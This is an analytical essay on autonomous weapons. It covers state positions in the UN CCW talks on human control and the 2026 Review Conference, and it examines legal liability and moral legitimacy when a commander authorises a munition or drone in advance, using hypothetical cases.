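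The objection has some merit for explainability, because existing law concerns a weapon's effects. But a commander can foresee those effects only if the weapon is predictable and reliable, so removing these two terms from the text weakens the case that a decision at launch is enough. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander could meet that requirement by knowing that the munition in Case A might strike up to 1% of the look-alikes it passes. A rule on reliability would at least have raised the question of whether that rate is acceptable.

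Human Rights Watch lists other losses:

- references to the weapon's design and development
- a reference to ethical considerations
- references to international law beyond IHL.

The last of these may be a smaller loss than it appears. The chair describes the text as covering international law "applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had proposed. Norway understood the phrase to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

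The chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some states would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken their existing duties.

Even the July draft lacked two restrictions that would have affected Case B. An earlier version had limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC asked the group to restore that limit and add a ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch lists neither among the adopted text's strengths, and the ICRC was still calling for such a ban in November. For now, the ordinary law on attacks is the main obstacle to Case B.

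### States that would accept judgement at deployment alone

Israel has the most permissive position of the states that described theirs in detail. It told the group that humans can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. It also objected to requiring humans to determine beforehand that an attack will be lawful, because this might demand a human determination for "each specific use". Israel's position goes further than that of most defenders of advance approval, who rely on the commander's assessment of a particular mission.

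On 1 September the **United States** named three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of human command, steps to limit civilian harm, and an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian deaths. Forces would have to monitor the weapon, or redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, only "to the extent feasible". A commander cut off from the munition by jamming could therefore still satisfy the American position.

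The chair's draft required only that people be able to limit the weapon's effects. The American proposal was stricter on this point, requiring them to do so wherever the law makes it necessary. But the United States rejected the phrase "in a timely manner" for deactivation, arguing that IHL does not impose time limits in the abstract. Ireland had worried that a long time might pass between the human judgement and the strike. The United States responded by allowing for intervention where feasible, but that does not settle when an assessment becomes too old to rely on, which is the main problem in the two-week version of Case A.

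The **United Kingdom** told the group that humans must judge an attack's expected effects, and that armed forces apply this judgement by controlling the weapon and the conditions of its use. It warned against focusing on one point in a weapon's life, because testing and design also help keep its use lawful. On this view, a decision at launch could be enough, as long as the earlier work supports it.

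**Russia** says that human control is important but that states should decide what form it takes. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Its statement sets no minimum level of control, so a state could treat the order to launch as enough.

**China's** position is harder to classify. It wanted human control to be the core of the text and supported the older phrase "human judgement and control". But it also wanted to keep only target types in the list of limits, because it found duration, area and scale too restrictive. It feared that the rule on changing mission parameters could amount to constant human control, and it preferred a duty to build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". In practice, these positions allow a launch decision with fewer limits than the commander in Case A sets.

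**Ukraine** supported the requirement to determine beforehand, from the anticipated effects, that an attack will comply with IHL. It compared this with the "reasonable military commander" standard developed by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Ukraine did not ask for supervision during the attack, but it opposed dropping the explanation of control, because some governments might exploit a vague term, and it wanted to keep the list of measures. Its declared national policy is stricter, prohibiting AI in the final stage of an attack.

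### States that want more than a decision at launch

Ireland proposed that humans must remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Panama, Colombia, Belgium and Pakistan supported the proposal, some with conditions. Singapore objected that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond, so a human could not intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which no human can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to.

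Norway offered a version meant to answer these objections. It holds that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but that the duty of constant care requires a new judgement when circumstances change. Whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. This doesn't require someone to watch a ship's gun during each burst, but it creates a difficulty for Case A when the refugees enter the sector, because a commander who hears about them cannot act on the news.

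Pakistan gave the clearest explanation of the disagreement with the United States. It said that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a diligent commander has done enough, whatever the weapon can do afterwards. Suppose that in Case A the dam bursts and drives people into the sector without warning. The commander has taken care but has no capacity to stop the munition. That can be acceptable on the American view, but on Pakistan's view the commander should not have used a munition that nobody could control.

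The American position fits the existing treaty better, since Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible. Pakistan's position has a practical advantage because it gives armed forces a reason to buy weapons they can still influence after launch.

Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair's August suggestions had left out, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway suggested that the weapon should need fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes. If that number were one, the drone in Case B would need new authorisation before firing its second missile at the neighbours who run out to help. With no link to receive that authorisation, the drone would have to end its mission after the first strike.

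### Does any state demand approval of each strike?

None of the first 24 states to speak on the afternoon of 1 September asked for a human to approve every strike. Sri Lanka came closest. It argued that the word "indirectly" creates a loophole that reduces human control to programming before the mission, and that letting algorithms run without continuous oversight undermines distinction and precaution. Continuous oversight requires a person to watch and be able to intervene, but not to approve each target. Sri Lanka also acknowledged the practical difficulties and said it was open to compromise.

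One can therefore want a treaty without wanting a human to approve each strike. Norway and the ICRC, which has pressed for a treaty for years, would both in some cases accept a human decision made before activation. A treaty along the lines they propose might forbid Case B but permit Case A.

Some national policies come closer to requiring human approval of each strike, but some governments are reconsidering them. British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor adds that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

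The official's argument about military disadvantage may be a good reason to drop a rule that goes beyond the law, but it has no bearing on whether a commander's earlier judgement is an adequate substitute. The effect of dropping the rule also depends on what "choose targets" means. The commander in Case A chooses a type of radar and a sector, and a government could call that choosing targets without changing its rule. If the rule means choosing each object, lifting it would bring British policy closer to what British diplomats already accept in Geneva.

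### The General Assembly and the Review Conference

States can also express a view in the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its previous resolution on the subject, *A/RES/80/57*, called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a new one. According to A News, the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and not all 163 states necessarily want binding rules, since an "instrument" can also be voluntary.

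The CCW's parties met on 16 November for their Review Conference, which is held about every five years. They were due to finish on 20 November but negotiated through the night. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted a new treaty and that Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. It also reports that Russia obstructed tougher limits by drawing out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules.

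Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the parties compromised and agreed to "develop" one, Yeni Şafak reports, citing Swiss public broadcasting. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

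The expert group will probably face the same disagreement about care and capacity, under the same consensus rule. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions met a similar obstacle in the CCW, so they negotiated stricter treaties outside it. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise limit what a commander could approve in advance but not bind some of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons.

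## Who answers when an authorised weapon kills the wrong people?

Whatever rules states agree on, some authorised weapons will strike people whom the law protects. Investigators then have to examine the commander's decision to deploy, knowing more than the commander did at the time. The commander may have committed a crime, the state may owe reparation, or both. It is also possible that nobody broke any rule or owes anything.

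### What a reasonable commander would have done

Lawyers call the rule against judging a commander's decision with hindsight the Rendulic rule, after a German general of the Second World War.

In the autumn of 1944, Lothar Rendulic's army was retreating from Finland into northern Norway ahead of Soviet troops. His men removed the people of Finnmark province and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports so that the Soviets could not use them. The Soviets did not follow as far as he said he had feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him in the Hostages case and acquitted him on this charge in 1948. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints the reasoning. The judges wrote that, with hindsight, the danger did not exist, but the conditions as they appeared to Rendulic were enough that he "could honestly conclude that urgent military necessity warranted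 the decision". They expressly declined to decide whether the necessity was real, so the acquittal did not establish that he was right to destroy Finnmark.

An error must now be both honest and objectively reasonable, according to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), which presents the findings of a book on the case. Attackers who err because they failed to check the available information have acted unreasonably. The article also gives reasons to doubt that Rendulic was honest. The plan to devastate the whole region seems to have come from the Nazi governor of Norway, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October, while Rendulic and his senior officers regarded it as a distraction from the retreat. The rule is now well established despite its poor origin.

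In the same judgment, the tribunal was much stricter about ignorance. Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in south-eastern Europe, faced charges over reprisal killings reported to his headquarters. The tribunal held that a commander who gets inadequate reports must ask for more, and cannot use a failure to ask as a defence. Those reports concerned troops' conduct rather than weapons tests, but the same reasoning applies. Not having read the munition's test results is a poor excuse for a commander who could have got them by asking.

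The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied a similar standard to Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the judges tested proportionality by asking what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. Half the victims of one shelling were soldiers. The judges still found it disproportionate because, according to the tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), excessive civilian harm was clearly to be expected when the attackers planned it.

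For an autonomous weapon, the relevant time is when it is activated, or the last moment somebody could have intervened. In Case A, a court would therefore examine the test results, the morning's reconnaissance and the limits on the search.

It is less clear how much a reasonable commander should understand about software. *Empathy at War*, a chapter in the book on the Hostages case, distinguishes whether an act was reasonable from what a reasonable commander would have done. Only the second question requires a judge to take the commander's perspective, which might favour an officer who had an hour to decide and no training in statistics. But Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that commanders must learn what their weapons can and cannot do, and that a lack of technical expertise is no defence.

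### Intent and accepted risk

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians on purpose commits the same war crime as one who uses a rifle. It is harder to convict a commander who wanted to destroy a radar but knew the weapon might hit something else.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Buchan and Tsagourias cite two judgments that interpret this requirement narrowly. In *Lubanga* (2012) the court held that recklessness (knowingly accepting a risk) is not enough. In *Katanga* (2014) it required virtual certainty, meaning the accused could hardly imagine the result not happening.

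Virtual certainty is a very high threshold. In the earlier Case B example, the drone had about an 84% chance of attacking at least one civilian with its four missiles. A commander who knew this would have taken an appalling risk, but one short of virtual certainty. With eight missiles the chance would be about 99%, and a court might well find that the threshold was met. In Case A, a commander who knew that all the enemy radars had left would also know that any strike would hit the wrong target.

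Repeated use makes intent harder to judge. If each mission has a 1% chance of killing protected people, a force that flies 500 missions can be more than 99% sure that this will happen at least once, even though the risk on any one mission is still only 1%. That near-certainty can't amount to intent by itself, or almost any long bombing campaign would be a crime.

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if death or serious injury results. In the *Galić* case, the Yugoslav tribunal (ICTY) held that "wilfully" covers recklessness, where attackers accept that a result may happen without being sure of it, but not mere negligence, where they fail to think about the result at all. The tribunal's appeals judges repeated this in the later *Strugar* case, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network quotes. The *Galić* judges also held that indiscriminate attacks may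 qualify as direct attacks on civilians. A commander who does not care what a weapon hits could therefore be guilty even if they hope it will hit a radar.

The Galić judgment is less clear about how careless an attacker may be about whether the victims are civilians. It requires the prosecution to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that they were. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, which the judges had just ruled out. The tribunal's summary omits those words.

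The tribunal closed in 2017, but it was interpreting a treaty that national courts also apply. A national court that followed its interpretation could therefore convict an officer whom the ICC would acquit.

A mistake of fact can also be a defence under Article 32 of the Rome Statute if it removes the mental state that the crime requires. Article 32 has no explicit requirement that the mistake be reasonable. The Lieber Institute article argues that the ICC should add one, so that commanders cannot benefit from deliberately avoiding the truth.

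### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Both critics and defenders of autonomous weapons find it attractive because it requires less than intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if they "should have known" about the crimes, which amounts to negligence. The prosecution must also show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, that the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures, and that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

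The doctrine applies as usual if a captain sends a drone to kill civilians and a colonel who knows about the plan does nothing. But if the captain made an honest mistake, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the colonel is not liable under this doctrine.

That leaves the weapon itself as the possible subordinate, an odd one because a commander cannot punish it and it has no guilty mind. Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, but the commander in Case A can no longer stop the munition once it enters the sector. Greater autonomy makes a weapon more like a soldier, but it often also reduces the commander's control over it.

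Buchan and Tsagourias nevertheless think the doctrine can be adapted. They write about cyber weapons such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and could not contact its operators once inside. They argue that soldiers and weapons both act within a system of command. Commanders control soldiers through training and orders, and weapons through programming, limits and supervision. The duty to punish becomes a duty to have the fault corrected or to withdraw the weapon.

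An autonomous weapon has no guilty mind, so one proposal is to treat the prohibited act alone as the underlying crime. The analogy is with a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. A court may excuse the soldier, but the commander who failed to prevent the killing must still answer for it.

The comparison with soldiers gives only limited support for holding commanders criminally responsible for a machine's wrong strikes. When a soldier shoots a civilian through a reasonable mistake, there is usually no crime for the commander to answer for. If every wrong strike by a machine counted as a crime, commanders would face greater liability for machines than for soldiers. Criminal courts are also wary of stretching a statute's words. The ICTY judges in Galić's case recalled that "penal statutes must be strictly construed", and the drafters of Article 28 of the Rome Statute had human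 forces in mind. Moreover, command responsibility punishes a failure to act, so it is a poor fit for a commander who launches a munition.

The proposal is also least useful for the least predictable weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to know that a weapon which learns and adapts is about to commit a crime. They answer that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon whose behaviour they could not reliably predict. This rightly moves the fault back to the decision to deploy, but then it matters little whether the weapon counts as a subordinate.

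Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, instead uses the doctrine in *Command Responsibility* to ask how much control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. He argues that commanders must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected. In his example, testing shows that an autonomous anti-tank weapon mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander could keep it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks.

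Miller also considers an objection he attributes to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, that nobody is liable when a well-tested weapon does something unforeseeable. He accepts this, but compares the weapon to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected error. The first such failure is a tragedy and probably not a violation. The commander must then have it investigated, and may be criminally liable for continuing to use the weapon without an investigation. If headquarters had passed on a wrong assessment of the weapon's reliability, the higher commander may face discipline instead.

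Miller says a failure can be unforeseeable only the first time. But each software update or new kind of terrain can expose a different fault, so there may be many unforeseeable failures. The force also has to notice a failure, and in Case A a strike on a weather radar could look like a success.

Command responsibility under existing law also probably doesn't cover a commander who ignores a known fault, because it applies to crimes committed by subordinates, and a faulty bomb is not a subordinate. The commander seems more likely to be charged with neglect of duty under the armed force's own disciplinary code.

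### State responsibility

A state can be responsible without anyone being guilty of a crime. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) applies the general rules of state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy in Case A because a military commander is an organ of the state, even when exceeding orders. Nobody has to prove that the commander had a guilty mind, unless the obligation itself requires one.

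Whether there was a breach is harder to settle. Pacholska imagines a weapon that guards a base against people as well as missiles. At night, villagers carrying machetes run towards the base to escape an armed group and ignore the base's warnings. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the weapon fires without further human review.

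Pacholska thinks the state may have broken no rule when the sentries made the mistake, if they had taken every feasible precaution, but that it did break the rules when the weapon fired by itself, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the targets. The second conclusion depends on sentries having been available to check the targets. Case A has no sentries, so the absence of a human check does not by itself prove a breach. An investigator would have to ask whether a surveillance flight, a better map or another weapon was feasible.

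Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the principle of distinction. Some say it does, because the rule does not mention intent. Others reply that nobody can "direct" an attack at civilians without some intention to do so. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view, including a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling may have destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. If this view is right, a careful state may owe nothing for a strike that mistakenly hits civilians. Pacholska stresses that this gap is older than AI, since it also applies to mistakes by human sentries.

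States sometimes pay victims without accepting legal liability. The United States did so after it bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, having mistaken it for another building. But states make such payments both for unlawful strikes and for those they consider lawful, so a payment is weak evidence that the state broke the law.

Pacholska suggests treating future weapons that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state. The state would then answer for what such a weapon did, and nobody would have to blame a commander who could not have understood it. This would help where the obstacle is attributing the weapon's conduct to the state, but not where the victims were killed by a reasonable mistake, because the state would have committed no breach.

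### War torts

Crootof has proposed filling the gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the person responsible pays compensation but does not go to prison. In a 2016 article she argued that autonomous weapons could seriously violate IHL without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should answer for these violations. A 2022 article extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks, for which states would also pay.

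Under the broader proposal, a family would not have to prove what the commander knew, which matters when the munition has destroyed its own records. They would still have to show whose munition it was. Paying for every wrongful death would give states a reason to run more trials and set tighter limits. Whoever paid would also see the total harm from repeated missions, which no single commander's adviser sees.

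States have little reason to volunteer for a compensation scheme. They would have to agree on who decides the claims, and a government at war may doubt that its enemy would also pay. A rich state could treat compensation as a running cost and change nothing. Compensation also does not satisfy people who want a named person to explain the decision.

### Case A with a wrong strike

Suppose the munition in Case A dives at a civilian weather radar mounted on a truck and kills the two meteorologists operating it. Its software confuses this model of weather radar with the enemy's. The commander's knowledge could differ in three ways:

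- **Good tests and tight limits.** The munition passed 2,900 trials without a false strike, and reconnaissance found only five look-alikes in the sector. The weather radar is a new model that nobody had been able to test, and it drove in after activation.
- **A known fault ignored.** The commander has read a report that the munition strikes this model three times out of ten. The map shows one in the sector, and the commander could have barred strikes around it but did not bother.
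- **No test data sought.** The same report is at headquarters and the same radar is on the map, but the commander never asked how the munition had performed and honestly believes it is reliable.

| Form of liability | Good tests and tight limits | Known fault ignored | No test data sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct crime, ICC standard | No | Probably not | No |
| Direct crime, ICTY standard | No | Probably | Only if the commander suspected a fault |
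| Command responsibility, as Buchan and Tsagourias adapt it | No | Probably | Probably |
| State responsibility | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| War torts, in the 2022 version | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the weapon was well tested and its use tightly limited, the commander had sound reasons to expect a lawful strike, and probably nobody is liable under existing law. Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, and others an accident. The armed force must still investigate, and the next commander to launch this munition can no longer say that the fault was unforeseeable.

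The commander who ignored the fault would probably not be convicted at the ICC, because a 30% risk is far from the virtual certainty the court requires. A conviction could be possible if the munition always struck this model of radar and no other transmitter was working. The commander would meet the ICTY's recklessness standard, having known that the munition might kill civilians and accepted that risk. The state is responsible because barring strikes around a known radar was a feasible precaution.

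It is harder than it should be to punish a commander for not asking for the data. The current Rendulic rule does not protect this commander, whose belief was honest but unreasonable. But a breach of duty is not always a crime, and failing to think about a danger is negligence, which "wilfully" does not cover. A commander who avoided the report because they suspected a fault would be more likely to be criminally liable. Adapting command responsibility would make the most difference here, since "should have known" describes this commander exactly. Without that change, the most likely penalty is military discipline, perhaps also for the staff who kept the report to themselves, as happened with the Patriot's test results.

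### Answering for a decision does not justify it

Governments that accept advance approval often add that a human must remain accountable. That condition is sensible, but meeting it does not show that the authorisation was adequate. In Case A, the commander who ignored the fault made the worst decision and is the easiest to hold liable. The commander who had good tests and tight limits made the best decision, but probably nobody answers for the resulting deaths.

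Whether someone can be held to account depends on their connection to the harm and on what a court can prove, while the adequacy of the authorisation depends on the commander's evidence, the limits in place and the military need before launch. Accepting responsibility afterwards therefore does not make an inadequate authorisation adequate, just as a drunk driver who is fully insured and admits fault after a crash was still not entitled to drive.

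Suppose the commander in Case B signs a statement accepting personal responsibility for every strike. The signature may help the victims' families later, but it gives the commander no better reason to launch, because the drone still cannot tell armed civilians from fighters.

An acquittal does not prove that the authorisation was adequate. The Nuremberg judges cleared Rendulic without finding that the destruction was necessary, and the ICC could clear a commander who knowingly took a 30% risk with other people's lives.

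Accountability can still improve decisions indirectly. Commanders who expect to be questioned afterwards are more likely to ask for test data, record their reasons and turn down a doubtful mission. But this works only if investigators can find out what happened. The munition in Case A destroys much of the evidence along with its target, so a careless commander has less to fear from an inquiry, and the checks before launch matter more.

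## Can a commander's authorisation make the killing morally legitimate?

A court can acquit a commander without deciding whether the killing was morally right. Philosophers have raised two main objections to advance approval. One is that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. The other is that the weapon may kill a person whose case nobody has considered, which would be a problem even if the weapon never made a mistake.

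### Nobody to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks who should stand trial for the machine's decision. His argument runs as follows:

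1. A war can be just only if there is somebody whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives cannot find out who killed them or why.
2. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers about the fault, or the machine may have learned from experience since it left them, so that they no longer control what it does.
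3. The officer gave the machine its orders, but the more it chooses its own targets, the less those orders determine what it does. At some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

An army could declare the officer responsible, but Sparrow argues that this moves the unfairness from the victims to the officer, who may be punished for something they could not control.

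He does not apply the argument to every autonomous weapon. He compares a weapon that is merely hard to predict to long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and leaves responsibility with the officer. This reasoning covers the munition in Case A, which matches pulses against a stored pattern and has no aims of its own. The drone in Case B has none either, so if it kills a surrendering fighter, it does so because his rifle matches the profile.

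Sparrow's remark about anti-personnel mines does apply to Case B. He says that when soldiers use them, no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, and that this shows a profound disrespect for each life. The commander in Case B has decided that the drone may kill people with rifles. But in the earlier example, six of the 18 armed people in the strip are civilians, and nobody has decided that any of those six should die.

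### Answering for a risk

Sparrow compares his advanced machines to child soldiers, who make life-and-death choices but are too young to bear full blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults under him responsible for the killings, because they armed the children and led them into action. Likewise, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive.

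This reply is convincing. The less an officer can predict what a weapon will do, the worse the decision to launch it, so unpredictability increases the officer's blame. Sparrow could respond that blame for a reckless launch is not the same as blame for killing those particular soldiers.

Some philosophers answer by asking what the commander controls. They define a person as controlling an outcome if it would reliably follow from an order they could give, and would reliably not happen without that order. By this definition, the commander in Case A controls whether people in the sector face the risk of a strike from this munition, but not whether it hits a particular radar, because it would have met another one first if the afternoon had gone slightly differently.

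They give the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Good intentions don't remove the responsibility either, and a person can be answerable for a risk without being at fault. Suppose the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The team's head has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even if it was reasonable.

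This answers Sparrow's worry about control, but almost any commander has this kind of control. If the reports from Bakhmut are true, whoever sent out drones to kill everything they saw also controlled whether people there faced a risk. To justify a launch, the commander needs to know how large the risk is and have a good enough reason to impose it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon study centre in Hawaii, similarly argues that the ethical problem is the machines' insufficient predictability, not their lack of responsibility. The philosopher Seumas Miller (not the US Army lawyer of the same surname) thinks that even self-learning weapons can be acceptable under some restricted conditions.

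The commander in Case A has evidence from 300 clean trials that the chance of a false strike is at most about 5% in a sector with five look-alikes. The drone in Case B has about an 84% chance of attacking at least one civilian. Both commanders are equally answerable for what they launch, so we cannot use the argument about responsibility to distinguish a defensible deployment from an indefensible one.

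### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Other people share responsibility for the risk a commander takes. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. Simpson and Müller explain how this could work by comparing a weapon to a bridge. A public authority decides how much the bridge must withstand, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers keep to the weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge meant for five tons, the driver is to blame. Nobody is to blame if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

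Under this proposal, public authorities would set the reliability required of an autonomous weapon, called the tolerance level. Manufacturers would build the weapon to meet that level, and commanders would use it only in the conditions for which the level was set. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the deaths that followed. If everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, though somebody might owe compensation. In principle, the level could allow one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants.

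Civilians could object that the only acceptable level of risk is zero, because they never agreed to the risk, they seem to gain nothing from it, and the army imposes it to keep its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller answer that the right comparison is with the same war fought by humans, not with peace. People who live below a new dam face a new danger, but they are better off if the valley used to flood more often than the dam is likely to burst. So the weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little as the technology allows.

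On one view, saving lives overall is not enough, because the army must be able to justify the risk to each person who bears it. In an example from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the other million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more people, but only by making a minority less safe.

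Case A could have the same pattern. Suppose the force would otherwise send pilots to bomb the radars. The munition has a smaller warhead than their bombs, but a pilot might see a van and turn away:

| | Risk to each person with pilots | Risk to each person with the munition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 farm residents | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
| 10 people on the road | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With these invented figures, the expected number of civilian deaths falls from about 0.10 to 0.06, but the people on the road face five times the risk. Simpson and Müller state their first condition for civilians as a group, and the munition meets it. But they justify the condition on the grounds that each person must be able to accept the risk, and the people on the road have reason to refuse it. The commander could address their objection by barring strikes near the road, though the munition would then miss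 some radars.

The comparison also depends on what the force would have done without the weapon. If no commander would risk a pilot's life to destroy one radar, there would be no attack without the munition, so using it only adds to the danger. Simpson and Müller leave open the related worry that these weapons could make it too easy to go to war.

Simpson and Müller want governments to regulate the weapons rather than ban them. But the government that sets the tolerance level is protecting its own soldiers, while the civilians at risk often live in the enemy's country and cannot vote on it. American policy has so far avoided setting a numerical level. Simpson and Müller would have international organisations help hold badly governed states to account, but that does not help much if a well-governed state sets a lax standard for people abroad.

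One of their examples of a weapon that could pass is close to Case A, as it patrols a border and attacks only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive heat signatures and shapes. The drone in Case B would fail because a third of its matches are civilians, and soldiers watching the strip could recognise at least some of those civilians by their behaviour.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and many governments have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons without settling what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be present without being in control, for example if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

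**Tracking** means that the weapon responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. For example, it should behave differently if children are at the target. Image software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies shows how this can fail. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking may be imperfect and that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

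**Tracing** means that the weapon's actions lead back to at least one person who can understand both what the weapon can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

A decision at launch can satisfy tracing, since tracing looks back to an earlier choice. However, one person must understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for its use. Tracing fails if the programmers know the weapon's faults but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. Something similar happened with the Patriot's test results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can yet learn everything they would need to know, from a weapon's accuracy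 to the enemy's ability to hack it. A commander should be able to learn enough about a munition that does one thing in open country, given the test results and time to study them.

Tracking is harder to ensure at launch because it concerns what the weapon does afterwards. If a van stops beside the radar truck in Case A, that is a new moral reason not to strike, but the munition cannot respond to it.

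The commander can make up for part of this by choosing where the munition is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists could stay under control if the cars had their own lanes. Barring strikes near farmhouses protects the families in them. To protect people in vans, the commander can only choose a sector where vans rarely go, or keep the munition away from roads.

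In Case B, the rifle often goes with a legitimate target but does not make the target legitimate, just as the snow in the wolf pictures often goes with a wolf but does not make the animal a wolf. The drone therefore fails the tracking condition, however well it recognises rifles.

Neither condition makes a deployment right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon to commit a crime may have it fully under control. Wood (2025) proposes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people keep control and responsibility when they use such weapons to extend their own will, but what they will may still be wrong.

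### Killing people whose case nobody has judged

Some critics would think it wrong to use the drone in Case B even if engineers improved it until it never mistook a civilian for a fighter and always recognised surrender.

Christof Heyns suggested in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2013) quotes the report's argument that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, "no other consideration can justify the deployment", however competent the machine. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, Heyns told the council that "the taking of any human life deserves as a minimum some deliberation".

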